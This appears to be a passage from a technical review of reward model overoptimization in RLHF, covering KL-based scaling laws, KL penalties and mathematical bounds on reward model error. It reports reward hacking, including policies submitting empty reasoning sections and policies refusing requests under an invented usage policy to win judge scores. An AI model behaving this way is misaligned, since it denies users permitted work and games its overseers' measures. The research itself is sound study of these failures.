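Larger proxies performed better. The fitted coefficients changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, the researchers could use the same α for all proxies and let only β fall as the proxy grew. The early gain at a given KL was therefore much the same for every proxy, and the main effect of a larger proxy was that true reward declined later and less steeply.

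More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not change the gold score, whereas training once on 8,000 different comparisons clearly improved it.

The effect of policy size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same proxy. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and improved less, but both peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. This is some of the best evidence for using KL to measure distribution shift within one method, although they tested only two sizes.

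Çağatan and Akgün (2025) found no such regularity in a later experiment, reported in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*. They trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts, and some runs used an entropy bonus, which rewards varied output, instead of a KL penalty. The models with 1 billion and 6.9 billion parameters drifted steadily from the reference policy without collapsing immediately, but the 2.8-billion-parameter model overoptimized severely at similar KLs. Çağatan and Akgün conclude that a workable KL budget depends on the model. They ran each configuration with only one random seed, so chance may partly explain why the middle size did worst.

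New comparisons also move the peak. Gao and colleagues consider what would happen if a developer split a run into k equal steps in d and trained a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the steps add up, the final gold score is

k·(d/k)·(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k).

With k rounds, the extra gain is βd log k, and the peak moves to k times its original d, or k² times its original KL. For a fixed total distance, going from one round to two adds 0.69βd, but going from three to four adds only 0.29βd. The diminishing gains in Wolf and colleagues' four-round experiment roughly fit this pattern, but their rounds restarted from the same policy, so the experiment does not directly test the formula.

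### Human preferences and direct alignment

The use of √KL as an axis goes back to Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained policies with up to 52 billion parameters against reward models fitted to human comparisons, and found that the reward model's score rose roughly linearly with √KL. This is expected for small changes to the policy, because reward changes in proportion to the size of the change and KL in proportion to its square. The lines were roughly parallel for policies of different sizes trained against the same reward model, so Bai and colleagues suggested that developers could use a small model's training run to estimate the result for a larger one.

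A straight-line rise in the reward model's score does not show that true reward is still rising. To look for overoptimization without new human labels, Bai et al. (2022) split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized the policy against one model and used the other as an independent check. The two scores agreed early in training, but later the check gave lower scores. Larger reward models were more robust to optimization. As Bai et al. acknowledge, the method can miss errors that both reward models share, and two models trained on the same kind of data are likely to share some.

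They also found that one policy could be overoptimized on some prompts and underoptimized on others. Its scores on prompts that tried to elicit harmful answers had moved to the upper edge of the range in the reward model's training data, while its scores on ordinary requests for help were still well inside that range. Earlier in the project, many policies had responded to anything remotely sensitive with the same exaggerated answers, for example advising users to seek therapy whenever they expressed displeasure. A KL averaged over all prompts would not show this difference between prompts.

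*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) examines whether the same pattern occurs in methods without a separate reward model. Direct Preference Optimization and related methods train the policy directly on the labelled comparisons, treating a multiple of log(π/π_ref) as the reward. The researchers trained Pythia models of three sizes with three such methods and seven strengths of the KL constraint. They then measured how often GPT-4 preferred the resulting summaries to those in the dataset.

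Win rates rose and then fell as KL increased. With weak constraints, policies did best after only a quarter of the training data and then got worse. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic curve in KL. Their best-of-n formula, a quadratic curve in √KL, fitted about as well as the reinforcement learning formula. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in √KL, but they don't show which formula is better.

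Policy size mattered more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiment. With the same settings, the smallest model reached much higher KLs and overoptimized almost immediately, while the largest was less prone to overoptimization. This is probably because the policy is also the reward model in these methods, so a larger policy means a larger reward model. Simple biases persisted even under a tight KL constraint, and response length explained more of the variation in log-ratios when the KL budget was small.

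In any experiment that uses a gold model, a gold score that never falls can mean that the policy has found an error that the proxy and the gold model share. A study with stronger models, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), used the 120-billion-parameter model gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge and trained smaller judges to imitate it. When the smaller judges scored directly, the policies trained against them overoptimized. When the judges reasoned before scoring, the policies reached very high gold scores by refusing the request, inventing a usage policy that forbade it, and adding an assessment that called the refusal appropriate. One such policy, trained from an 8-billion-parameter model, won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1.

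### The KL penalty as early stopping

Gao and colleagues compared runs with different KL penalty strengths and found that the gold score depended only on the KL that the policy had reached. A stronger penalty made KL level off sooner, so the policy stopped at an earlier point on the same curve. The penalty did not improve the trade-off between KL and gold score, as it might have if it had steered the policy away from responses that the reward model misjudges. The developer could have obtained the same gold score by ending an unpenalized run early.

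At a given KL, the penalty raised the proxy score but left the gold score unchanged, so the penalized policies had a larger reward model error. The researchers therefore ran all their other reinforcement learning experiments without a penalty. They warn that the result may be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters. PPO also slows the growth of KL by limiting how far the policy moves in each update. This seemed to cause less overoptimization than an explicit penalty, and the researchers could not explain why.

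Other experiments give mixed evidence on whether a KL penalty helps. Bai and colleagues used a penalty of only 0.001 per nat and thought that it might be unnecessary. Their KLs were typically below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 points from the reward, about the difference between a 50% and a 52.5% chance of winning a comparison. Liu and colleagues left the penalty out after finding that it did not improve performance. By contrast, *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO with an ordinary reward model did much better with a KL penalty than without one. In Çağatan and Akgün's experiments, runs with a KL penalty also stayed stable at learning rates that made runs with an entropy bonus overoptimize.

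These findings don't necessarily conflict. If an unpenalized run continues past its peak in true reward, a penalized run that stopped sooner will end with a better policy, but early stopping would have the same effect. To show that the penalty does more than early stopping, an experiment would have to compare true reward at matched KLs throughout both runs, rather than only comparing the final policies.

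The peak in true reward can also shift when the optimization method accounts for the reward model's training data. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) presents a method that models the region covered by that data and keeps the policy inside it. The method avoided overoptimization at larger KLs than a KL penalty did. A KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, but the reward model is also reliable in some regions farther away.

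### Reasoning training without a KL penalty

Developers of reasoning models have often dropped the KL penalty. *DAPO* (2025), a training system for models that write long chains of reasoning, omits it on the grounds that such a model moves far from its starting point anyway. Its reward is 1 if the final answer matches the known answer and −1 if it doesn't. Since there is no learned reward model, the policy can't leave a reward model's training distribution, so a large KL is much weaker evidence of error than it would be with a reward model.

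In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note that the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo language models have also dropped the KL penalty for rule-based rewards. They warn that dropping it with a reward model or a language-model judge risks reward hacking, in which the policy exploits errors in the reward. Their alternative, which penalizes large policy gradients, outperformed a KL penalty with reward models, rule-based rewards and language-model judges.

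Training can collapse without a KL penalty even when the rewards are rule-based. This happened easily in *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), where a penalty weight of just 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. A weight this small probably stabilized the training without holding the policy close to its starting point. The policy also learned to hack the reward by submitting answers with an empty reasoning section. When the researchers added a reward for length, the policy sometimes earned it by repeating empty sections.

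A strong KL penalty also has drawbacks. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) studies reward hacking in training with automatically checked answers. In one setting, training with little or no penalty made hacking rarer. Raising the penalty's weight to 0.3 cancelled that improvement and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%, averaged over ten random seeds. The penalty pulls the policy back towards the reference policy's mix of correct answers and exploits, so it helps only if that mix is better than the one training would have reached without it.

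## How much reward model error can a given KL allow?

A KL value limits how much the average reward model error can rise, provided that large errors are rare enough among the reference policy's responses. A developer can check this condition reasonably well at small KLs, but at the KLs that reinforcement learning often reaches, it depends on responses too rare to sample.

### The bound for well-behaved errors

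Let e(x, y) be the reward model's error on a response and ē its average under π_ref. The bound follows from the Donsker–Varadhan inequality, which holds for any function f of the response:

E_π[f] ≤ KL(π‖π_ref) + log E_ref[exp(f)].

This restates the fact that no policy can exceed log Z on the KL-penalized objective, with f as the score and β = 1.

Now set f = t·(e − ē) for some positive t and divide by t:

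E_π[e] − ē ≤ KL/t + (1/t)·log E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))].

The last term depends on how often π_ref produces responses with large errors. The error is *sub-Gaussian* with scale σ if E_ref[exp(t(e − ē))] ≤ exp(t²σ²/2) for every t, which roughly means that its extreme values are no more common than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. In that case the right-hand side is at most KL/t + tσ²/2. This is smallest at t = √(2·KL)/σ, which gives

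E_π[e] − ē ≤ σ√(2·KL).

The average error can therefore rise by at most 1.4σ at 1 nat, 4.5σ at 10 nats and 10σ at 50 nats. If σ is half a point of reward, 10 nats allow a rise of 2.2 points. A reward model that overrates a response by 2.2 points gives it a 90% chance of beating an equally good one.

The bound covers only the rise in average error above the reference policy's. Errors already present at a KL of zero, such as the length bias that Stiennon and colleagues found, add to that rise.

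Without further assumptions, this bound is the tightest possible, because one policy reaches it exactly. If the error e is normally distributed under π_ref with variance σ², and a policy multiplies each response's probability by exp(t·e) and renormalizes, the average error rises by tσ² at a KL of t²σ²/2. This policy optimizes only the error, while an actual policy optimizes the score, which also includes the true reward. In the earlier example, where true reward and noise are independent and the noise has half the variance of the true reward, the ideal policy's error rises by 58% of the bound, or 2.6σ at 10 nats, and its true reward rises by twice as much.

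The bound also holds for averages over prompts, but the error on individual prompts can rise by more than the bound. If a policy's KL from the reference is 100 nats on a tenth of the prompts and zero on the rest, the reported KL is 10 nats, but the error on the affected prompts can rise by 14σ.

Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, proved a bound of the same form for analysts who look at their data before choosing which result to report. In place of KL, they use the mutual information between the analyst's choice and the noise in the results. For example, a researcher might correlate 2,000 genes with weight change and report the strongest correlation. That choice carries at most log 2,000, or 7.6 nats, of information about the noise, so on average the reported value is at most 3.9σ too high, where σ is the scale of the noise. Picking the gene in advance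 causes no bias, because the choice then carries no information about the noise. The bound is nearly exact for the largest of many independent normal variables. Optimizing a policy involves the same kind of selection, because it favours responses with high scores, and some of those scores are high by mistake.

### Scores with a fixed range

If the error always stays within an interval of width w, it is sub-Gaussian with σ at most w/2, and the bound becomes w√(KL/2). Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, derives this version for reward model error from Pinsker's inequality, which bounds the total variation distance between two distributions by √(KL/2). Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two policies give to the same set of responses.

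For a score between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the change in the average to √(KL/2). This reaches 1, the whole range of the score, at 2 nats, so the inequality gives no useful limit from there on. Best-of-20 sampling exceeds 2 nats by the usual formula. The limit is even less useful for the error. If the score and the true reward both lie between 0 and 1, the error lies between −1 and 1, so the width of its range, w, is 2 and the limit doubles. An average error that starts at zero can't exceed 1 anyway, and the bound reaches 1 at half a nat.

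*Outlier-robust Mean Estimation near the Breakdown Point via Sum-of-Squares* (2024) recommends the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality when the KL is above 2 nats. The inequality limits total variation to √(1 − e^(−KL)), which never reaches 1 but is so close to it in this range that the difference has little practical value.

| KL (nats) | Rise in a sub-Gaussian error | Change in a 0–1 score, Pinsker | Change in a 0–1 score, Bretagnolle–Huber |
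|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.45σ | 0.22 | 0.31 |
| 0.5 | 1.0σ | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 1 | 1.4σ | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 2.0σ | no limit | 0.93 |
| 10 | 4.5σ | no limit | 0.99998 |
| 50 | 10σ | no limit | just under 1 |

The sub-Gaussian bound can still be informative at 10 nats if σ is much smaller than the range. For example, an error with a range of 1 and a σ of 0.1 can then rise by at most 0.45. But assuming such a small σ is a strong assumption, because it requires errors near the far end of the range to be extremely rare.

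These are all upper limits, and a policy can stay far below them. Wahi gives an example with three outputs that the starting policy produces equally often. All three have a true reward of 0, but the proxy wrongly scores the second at 1, so the starting policy has an average error of 0.33. A policy with probabilities of 0.7, 0.15 and 0.15 has a KL of 0.280 nats and an average error of only 0.15, because it moved away from the wrongly scored output. Another, with probabilities of 0.33, 0.40 and 0.27, has a much smaller KL of 0.013 nats but an average error of 0.40. Its error rose by 0.07, close to the 0.08 that the bound allows.

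### Why nobody can check the assumption

The sub-Gaussian bound depends on σ, which can be much larger than the standard deviation of the error in a sample. Suppose the error has a standard deviation of 1 on nearly all responses, but one response in a million belongs to a class that the reward model overrates by 30 points. A developer who collects true rewards for 10,000 responses has a 99% chance of seeing none from this class. The measured standard deviation will then be about 1, and even the exact standard deviation over all responses differs from 1 by less than 0.001.

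Now let optimization raise the probability of the odd class to one half. The KL is

0.5·log(0.5/0.000001) + 0.5·log(0.5/0.999999) ≈ 6.2 nats.

With σ = 1, the bound would limit the rise to 3.5 points, but the actual rise is 15. The theorem is still correct, because the error in this example is sub-Gaussian only with a σ of about 5.7, which gives a limit of about 20 points. But the developer could not have learned that σ from the sample.

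Confirming that the reward model's errors are well behaved quickly gets harder as KL grows, because a developer would need true rewards for increasingly rare responses. At a given KL, the worst-case policy concentrates on responses whose total probability under π_ref is roughly e^(−KL). That is about one in 22,000 at 10 nats, one in 485 million at 20 nats, and one in 5 × 10²¹ at 50 nats.

There is also no strong reason to expect sub-Gaussian errors. *Dependence Measures Bounding the Exploration Bias for General Measurements* (2016) criticizes Russo and Zou's assumption on the grounds that measurements in natural language processing often have longer tails, and replaces mutual information with other measures for such cases. If the error is heavy-tailed, a small KL may not limit it at all.

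### The same ceiling for the score

The derivation uses no special property of the error, so it also applies to the reward model's score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees for Policy Alignment in Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the score is sub-Gaussian under the reference policy with scale σ_r, no policy can gain more than σ_r√(2·KL). Mroueh prefers this bound to Pinsker's inequality because most reward models end in a linear layer, whose output is unbounded.

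This ceiling is one explanation for why proxy scores grow with √KL in the experiments. It depends only on the score's distribution under π_ref, so a better optimization algorithm can't exceed it. Even a score made of pure noise could rise in the same way.

The ceiling on a policy's gain is higher when scores have longer upper tails. For *sub-gamma* scores, whose tails lie between sub-Gaussian and exponential, Mroueh's bound is σ_r√(2·KL) + c·KL, where c measures how long the upper tail is. With σ_r = 1 and c = 0.5, the ceiling at 50 nats is 35 instead of 10. Developers can partly check for longer tails, because scores are easy to collect. If a policy's average score exceeds the reference policy's by more than √(2·KL) standard deviations of the reference policy's scores, those scores have longer tails than a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. This test covers only the score,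 and the error may have longer tails.

Exchanging the two policies in the inequality gives a second upper bound, σ_π√(2·KL(π_ref‖π)), where σ_π describes the score's tails under the optimized policy. Mroueh uses the lower of the two bounds. The second can be lower when the optimized policy's scores fall in a narrow range, but the forward KL in it may be very large.

Mroueh also carries the ceiling over from the proxy to the true reward. Under a KL penalty, the gain in true reward is at most the gain in score minus a term for how much the proxy overrates good responses. If that term is at least δ times a KL, then

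gain in true reward ≤ σ_r√(2·KL(π‖π_ref)) − δ·KL(π°‖π_ref),

where π° is the policy that would be optimal for the true reward under the same penalty. A square root minus a term proportional to KL resembles the hump that Gao and colleagues measured for best-of-n. The downward part, however, comes from the assumption that overrating grows with distance. The theorem shows what such overrating would do to true reward, and leaves open whether a particular reward model has it.

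### KL as a number of samples

A KL value can also be read as a sample size. Importance weighting, which Ackermann and colleagues applied to comparisons, can also estimate the average of a function f under π, such as the true reward, from responses that π_ref produced:

(1/n)·Σ f(yᵢ)·π(yᵢ|x)/π_ref(yᵢ|x), with each yᵢ sampled from π_ref.

Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that estimating an average under π from π_ref samples takes about e^KL samples, and that far fewer are not enough. This holds when log(π/π_ref) is close to its average, the KL, for most responses drawn from π. A typical response from π is then about e^KL times rarer under π_ref, and all the typical responses together have a probability of about e^(−KL) under π_ref. A sample much smaller than e^KL will probably contain none of them.

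More exactly, let n = exp(KL + t) for a positive t. The expected error of the estimate is then at most

‖f‖·(e^(−t/4) + 2√P(log-ratio > KL + t/2)),

where ‖f‖ is the root mean square of f under π and the probability refers to responses from π. With only n = exp(KL − t) samples, the method fails even for f = 1, where the weights alone should average 1. The probability that they average at least 1 − δ is no more than

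e^(−t/2) + P(log-ratio ≤ KL − t/2)/(1 − δ).

Both results are useful only if the log-ratio seldom strays far from the KL.

Chatterjee and Diaconis illustrate the result with binomial distributions. Suppose π_ref is the distribution of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, and π is the same for a coin that lands heads 70% of the time. The KL is 8.2 nats, so the required sample size, roughly exp(KL), is around 3,700. This figure is rough because the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 3.9 nats, a factor of almost 50 in either direction. The usual calculation, based on the variance of the estimate, gives 2.8 million samples, which is the chi-squared divergence plus one. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies the theorem to rare events, notes that exp(KL) never exceeds this quantity and that the gap can be arbitrarily large. The gap arises because a few huge weights can dominate an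 average of squared ratios but have less effect on an average of logarithms.

When the log-ratio does not stay near its average, exp(KL) can be far below the number of samples needed. Chatterjee and Diaconis describe a case much like the odd class above, in which π_ref chooses evenly among N points and π puts about half of its probability on one of them. With a million points, the KL is 6.2 nats, so exp(KL) is about 500. But the estimate misses half of π until the sample includes the special point, which takes about a million draws. The error can't be detected from a sample without that point, because every point in it has the same modest weight. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) also derives minimum sample sizes from both KL and chi-squared divergence, and constructs functions whose estimates are probably well off when the sample is smaller than these minimums.

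### What the labelled data can have covered

A reward model also learns from a finite sample, so it is natural to compare the KL with the logarithm of the dataset size. For 100,000 responses sampled from π_ref, that logarithm is 11.5 nats. If the policy's KL is much larger than this, and its log-ratio varies little between responses, the dataset probably contains few or no responses like the ones the policy now produces.

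*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) shows how a reward model can fail on responses that are rare in the data. Its example has three responses with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. The dataset compares the first with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the third response has a 27% chance of winning that one comparison. If it wins, the best-fitting scores put it infinitely far above the first, and a policy that follows them gets a true reward of 0. The third response is one of 2,002 in the dataset. If π_ref produces it equally often, a policy that always gives it has a KL of log 2,002, or 7.6 nats. In general, under the same assumption, a KL of log n allows a policy to rely entirely on a response that appears once among n labelled responses.

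Neural reward models don't assign infinite scores after one pass over the data, and they also learn from similar responses. A model trained on many polite refusals can score a new one accurately, even if its exact wording has a probability of e^(−80) under π_ref. In the first round of Wolf and colleagues' experiment, the gold score collapsed only beyond a KL of about 200 nats, although the logarithm of the dataset size would be only 9.2 even with 10,000 labelled responses. A KL above that logarithm is a reason to collect labels on the policy's current responses, but only weak evidence that the reward model is already wrong about them.

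### How the KL budget should grow with the data

A limit on KL reduces the damage a faulty reward model can do but does not correct the model, which is why *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the limit "a last-resort hedge". More comparisons can improve the reward model itself. Aouad and colleagues ask how far a policy should move for a given number of comparisons.

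Their theory starts from a large pool of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each prompt makes a random fraction p of the pool suitable as answers. The developer has M comparisons between pairs chosen without knowledge of the rewards, and a KL budget of K nats. The reference policy chooses without regard to reward. Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy based on this data can gain more true reward than

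σ√(2·min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The K half of the bound comes from applying the same Donsker–Varadhan argument to true reward instead of error. The other half comes from counting responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of them suit a given prompt. The data contains no information about any other responses, so choosing one of those brings no expected gain. At best, the policy picks the largest of about 2pM normal variables, and the expected maximum grows with the square root of the logarithm of their number. The same limit holds whether the labels are always correct or follow the Bradley–Terry model.

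The paper shows that the limit is nearly attainable by using all M comparisons on about √(2M) responses, so that each is compared with every other. This reveals their full ranking, or an approximate one if the labels are noisy. For large budgets, picking the best suitable response among them gives a gain within a factor of √2 of the limit.

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow like log(pM), because a smaller budget leaves information in the comparisons unused and a larger one risks overoptimization. Collecting ten times as many comparisons then increases the budget by only 2.3 nats. Even with p = 1, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the second term from 7.1 to 13.3 nats and the maximum gain from 3.8σ to 5.2σ.

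The theorem limits true reward, so it bears on reward model error only indirectly. Beyond log(1 + 2pM) nats, any further rise in score above the maximum possible gain in true reward must be error. The score need not rise that far, however. If the reward model scored every response at its expected true reward given the comparisons, the average score would match the average true reward at any KL, and both would level off. The theory therefore predicts a plateau, and the fall in true reward seen in experiments requires a reward model that is overconfident about responses for which it has little data.

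To test the predicted growth, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They used a 4-billion-parameter reference policy to sample 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then paired the responses to get 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons on two prompts to all 300,000. For each proxy, they applied best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples to 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score at any n. They repeated the test with the ideal policy for the KL-penalized objective, which they approximated by reweighting the same samples.

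The peak gold score rose with √log M, as predicted. The next table shows how much variation (R²) several formulas explained for the smallest proxy under best-of-n.

| Formula | R², labels without noise |
|---|---|
| √log M | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M, but for the smallest proxy it can't distinguish √log M from log M. With noisy labels, which reversed about a third of the preferences, log M fitted slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). The two are hard to distinguish because log M only doubles over the tested range, and a square root is almost a straight line over a doubling. For the two larger proxies with noise-free labels, √log M fitted significantly better.

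The results support the predicted height of the peak more strongly than the rule for choosing K. The search went up to best-of-8,192, which has a KL of about 8 nats. With 300,000 comparisons, the theory recommends a KL above 8 nats unless p is below about 0.5%, so the search may have stopped before reaching the recommended KL.

The mechanism must also differ from the one in the proof, where a policy gains only by choosing responses that appear in the comparisons. The test prompts were all new, so the proxies must have generalized from one prompt to another. The theory represents this generalization only through the single number p. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, so the rule can indicate how a KL budget should change as the dataset grows, but not what the budget should be.

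The gold scores were not normally distributed either. For all four prompts that Aouad and colleagues examined, the lower tail was longer than the upper tail. They took preferences from the gold model and only selected or reweighted samples from a fixed policy. They leave tests with human preferences and trained policies to future work.

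## How can two policies at the same KL have very different reward model error?

KL is an average, so a huge increase in the probability of a few responses can produce the same value as a modest increase in the probability of many. Reward model error depends on which responses became more likely. Two policies can therefore have the same KL even though one exploits the reward model's worst errors and the other produces responses that the reward model scores with almost no error.

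### Two policies at 1.06 nats

Suppose a reward model scores almost every response correctly but overrates one class of responses by 10 points. The reference policy gives this class a probability of one in a million, so the reward model's average error on the reference policy's responses is 0.00001.

Policy A gives the overrated class 10% of its probability and otherwise responds like the reference policy. Its KL is

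0.1·log(0.1/0.000001) + 0.9·log(0.9/0.999999) ≈ 1.06 nats,

and its average error is 0.1 × 10, or 1.0.

Policy B gives only responses that open with a certain greeting. These make up 34.8% of the reference policy's output, and B keeps their relative proportions. Each becomes 1/0.348, or 2.9, times as likely, so the KL is also 1.06 nats (log 2.9). If none of these responses belongs to the overrated class, the average error is zero. Even if every response in the class opens with the greeting, the probability of the class rises only to 2.9 in a million, and the average error stays below 0.00003.

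Nine in ten of A's responses have a log-ratio of about −0.1, and the rest have a log-ratio of 11.5, for an average of about 1.06. Every response from B has a log-ratio of 1.06.

At 1.06 nats, the average error can be anywhere from 0 to 1.0. The upper limit is 1.0 because any policy that puts more than 10% of its probability on the class has a larger KL, however it distributes the rest. The sub-Gaussian bound on the rise in error is 2.8 points for both policies, because it depends on the policy only through KL.

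Policies A and B illustrate the two reasons Gao and colleagues gave for not using KL to compare optimization methods. A small, targeted change can matter a lot, and other changes can add KL without affecting the reward. A policy with ten independent habits like B's greeting has a KL of 10.6 nats, but its average error is still 0.00001 if none of the habits is related to the overrated class.

When the policy has moved only slightly, a simple formula covers all these cases. Suppose optimization favours some feature f of the responses, so that π is proportional to π_ref·exp(t·f) for a small t. Then

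rise in average error ≈ Corr(f, e)·σ_e·√(2·KL),

where the correlation between the feature and the error e, and the error's standard deviation σ_e, are those under π_ref. The correlation can be anything from −1 to 1, so the same small KL can raise the error, lower it or leave it unchanged. When the policy optimizes the reward model's score, f is the score.

Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, derive the corresponding formula for true reward. They study robots that sample many action sequences and give more weight to those with high learned scores. They prove that as the ideal KL-penalized policy moves away from the reference, true reward rises exactly when score and true reward are positively correlated among the policy's current choices. True reward therefore peaks at the KL where this correlation disappears.

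### Best-of-n and rare responses

Best-of-7 sampling has nearly the same KL as A and B, at most 1.09 nats by the usual formula. But it can only return a response it has drawn, and the chance that any of its seven draws comes from the overrated class is at most seven in a million.

This is because best-of-n never makes a response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy. Beirami and colleagues derive the exact probabilities, which show that this limit holds for common responses as well as rare ones.

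| Policy | KL (nats) | Largest density ratio | Chance of an overrated response | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.06 | 100,000 | 10% | 1.0 |
| B | 1.06 | 2.9 | at most 2.9 in a million | below 0.00003 |
| Best-of-7 | at most 1.09 | at most 7 | at most 7 in a million | at most 0.00007 |

To return an overrated response 10% of the time, best-of-n would need an n of at least 105,000. Its KL would then be 10.6 nats by the usual formula, ten times that of A.

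This does not make best-of-n safer than reinforcement learning at equal KL. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it overoptimized at a lower KL. The limit on the density ratio protects only against errors on very rare responses, but a reward model can also be wrong about common ones. Suppose the overrated class had a 5% probability under π_ref and received the highest scores. Best-of-7 would then return an overrated response 30% of the time, and its average error would be 3.0. A policy with the same KL, all of it from an unrelated greeting, would still have an average error of 0.5. Part of the KL from reinforcement learning comes from such unrelated changes.

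*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proves that best-of-n can overoptimize once n is large enough. In the paper's experiments on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, the reward model's score kept rising as n grew, but the share of correct answers rose and then fell.

### A bound from the chi-squared divergence

Tang and colleagues derive a bound that separates policy A from policy B. Let w = π/μ be the ratio between the policy and the reward model's training distribution. The average error under π is then a weighted average over the training distribution:

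E_π[e] = E_μ[w·e].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the product of the two root mean squares:

|E_π[e]| ≤ √E_μ[w²] · √E_μ[e²].

The chi-squared divergence is E_μ[(w − 1)²], which equals E_μ[w²] − 1 because w averages 1 under μ. So

|E_π[e]| ≤ √(1 + χ²(π‖μ)) · √E_μ[e²].

The last factor is the root mean squared error on the training distribution. The bound holds whenever this factor and χ² are finite, and it limits the whole average error, not just the increase over the reference policy's average error.

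Suppose the labelled responses came from π_ref. The root mean squared error is then √(0.000001 × 10²), or 0.01, for every policy, and only the other factor changes:

| Policy | 1 + χ² | √(1 + χ²) | Bound on average error | Actual average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10,001 | 100 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| B | 2.87 | 1.70 | 0.017 | below 0.00003 |
| Best-of-7 | at most 3.77 | 1.94 | 0.019 | at most 0.00007 |

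The best-of-7 value comes from Mroueh, who shows that the chi-squared divergence of best-of-n is at most (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). The bound for A is nearly exact. The bound for B is almost 600 times too high but still far below the bound for A.

Bakshi and Bose sharpen the inequality by showing that the average error exceeds the reference policy's by at most σ_e·√χ², where σ_e is again the error's standard deviation under π_ref. This bound is zero when the policy equals π_ref, and no smaller bound holds for every error with the same σ_e. A policy reaches the bound when the reward model overrates each response in proportion to how much its probability has grown, as happens with A.

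Tang and colleagues define both distributions over prompt-response pairs, so their bound also covers prompt shift. They split √(1 + χ²) into a factor for prompts and a factor for the policy. In the earlier example, coding questions made up 1% of the labelled prompts and half of the optimization prompts, so the prompt factor is √(0.5²/0.01 + 0.5²/0.99), or 5.0. The average error could therefore be up to five times the root mean squared training error before the policy has changed. The policy factor is the largest value over all prompts, so it can be very large even if the policy has moved far on only one prompt.

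### Why a small KL does not imply a small chi-squared divergence

Take w as the density ratio π/π_ref. The logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms, so

KL(π‖π_ref) = E_π[log w] ≤ log E_π[w] = log(1 + χ²(π‖π_ref)).

A small chi-squared divergence therefore guarantees a small KL, but a small KL does not limit the chi-squared divergence. For policy A, log(1 + χ²) is 9.2 and the KL is 1.06. If a class has a probability of 10⁻¹² under π_ref and the policy gives it 0.1%, the KL is 0.02 nats and the chi-squared divergence is about a million. With rarer and rarer classes, the KL can go to zero while the chi-squared divergence goes to infinity. This is why some training methods penalize chi-squared divergence, either alongside KL or instead of it.

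The same inequality shows why the chi-squared bound is of little use after long training. It implies that √(1 + χ²) is at least e^(KL/2), which is 148 at 10 nats and about 72 billion at 50 nats. Policy B reaches this minimum because all its responses have the same density ratio. A policy whose density ratio varies across responses has a larger chi-squared divergence at the same KL. The sub-Gaussian bound allows a rise of only 4.5σ at 10 nats, but it requires a much stronger assumption about rare errors.

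The chi-squared bound becomes less useful for best-of-n as n grows. True reward rises by at least the rise in score minus σ_e·√χ², the worst-case rise in error. Suppose the scores are normally distributed under π_ref. Best-of-7 then raises the average score by 1.35 standard deviations, and √χ² is at most 1.66, so the bound guarantees a gain in true reward if the error's standard deviation, σ_e, is less than 81% of the score's. Best-of-1,000 raises the average score by 3.24 standard deviations, but the limit on √χ² rises to 22.3, so the bound guarantees a gain only if σ_e is below 15% of the score's standard deviation.

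Bakshi and Bose prove a similar result for a robot that always carries out its highest-scoring plan. In their experiments, harder search cut the true return by up to 76%, even though the reward models still agreed with 75% to 97% of held-out labels. But within each task, the true return fell roughly along a single curve in √KL. So KL can track the decline within one method even when it can't bound the error.

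Some loss of the size that the chi-squared bound suggests is unavoidable in the worst case. Let ε be the reward model's root mean squared error on π_ref's responses, and consider a better policy whose 1 + χ² is at least 16. Huang and colleagues prove that for any way of choosing responses with such a reward model, there are cases where the result falls short of the better policy by at least

¼·ε·√(1 + χ²).

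When ε is 0.01 and 1 + χ² is 10,000, the shortfall is 0.25 points. The best responses can be so rare under π_ref that large errors on them hardly affect ε.

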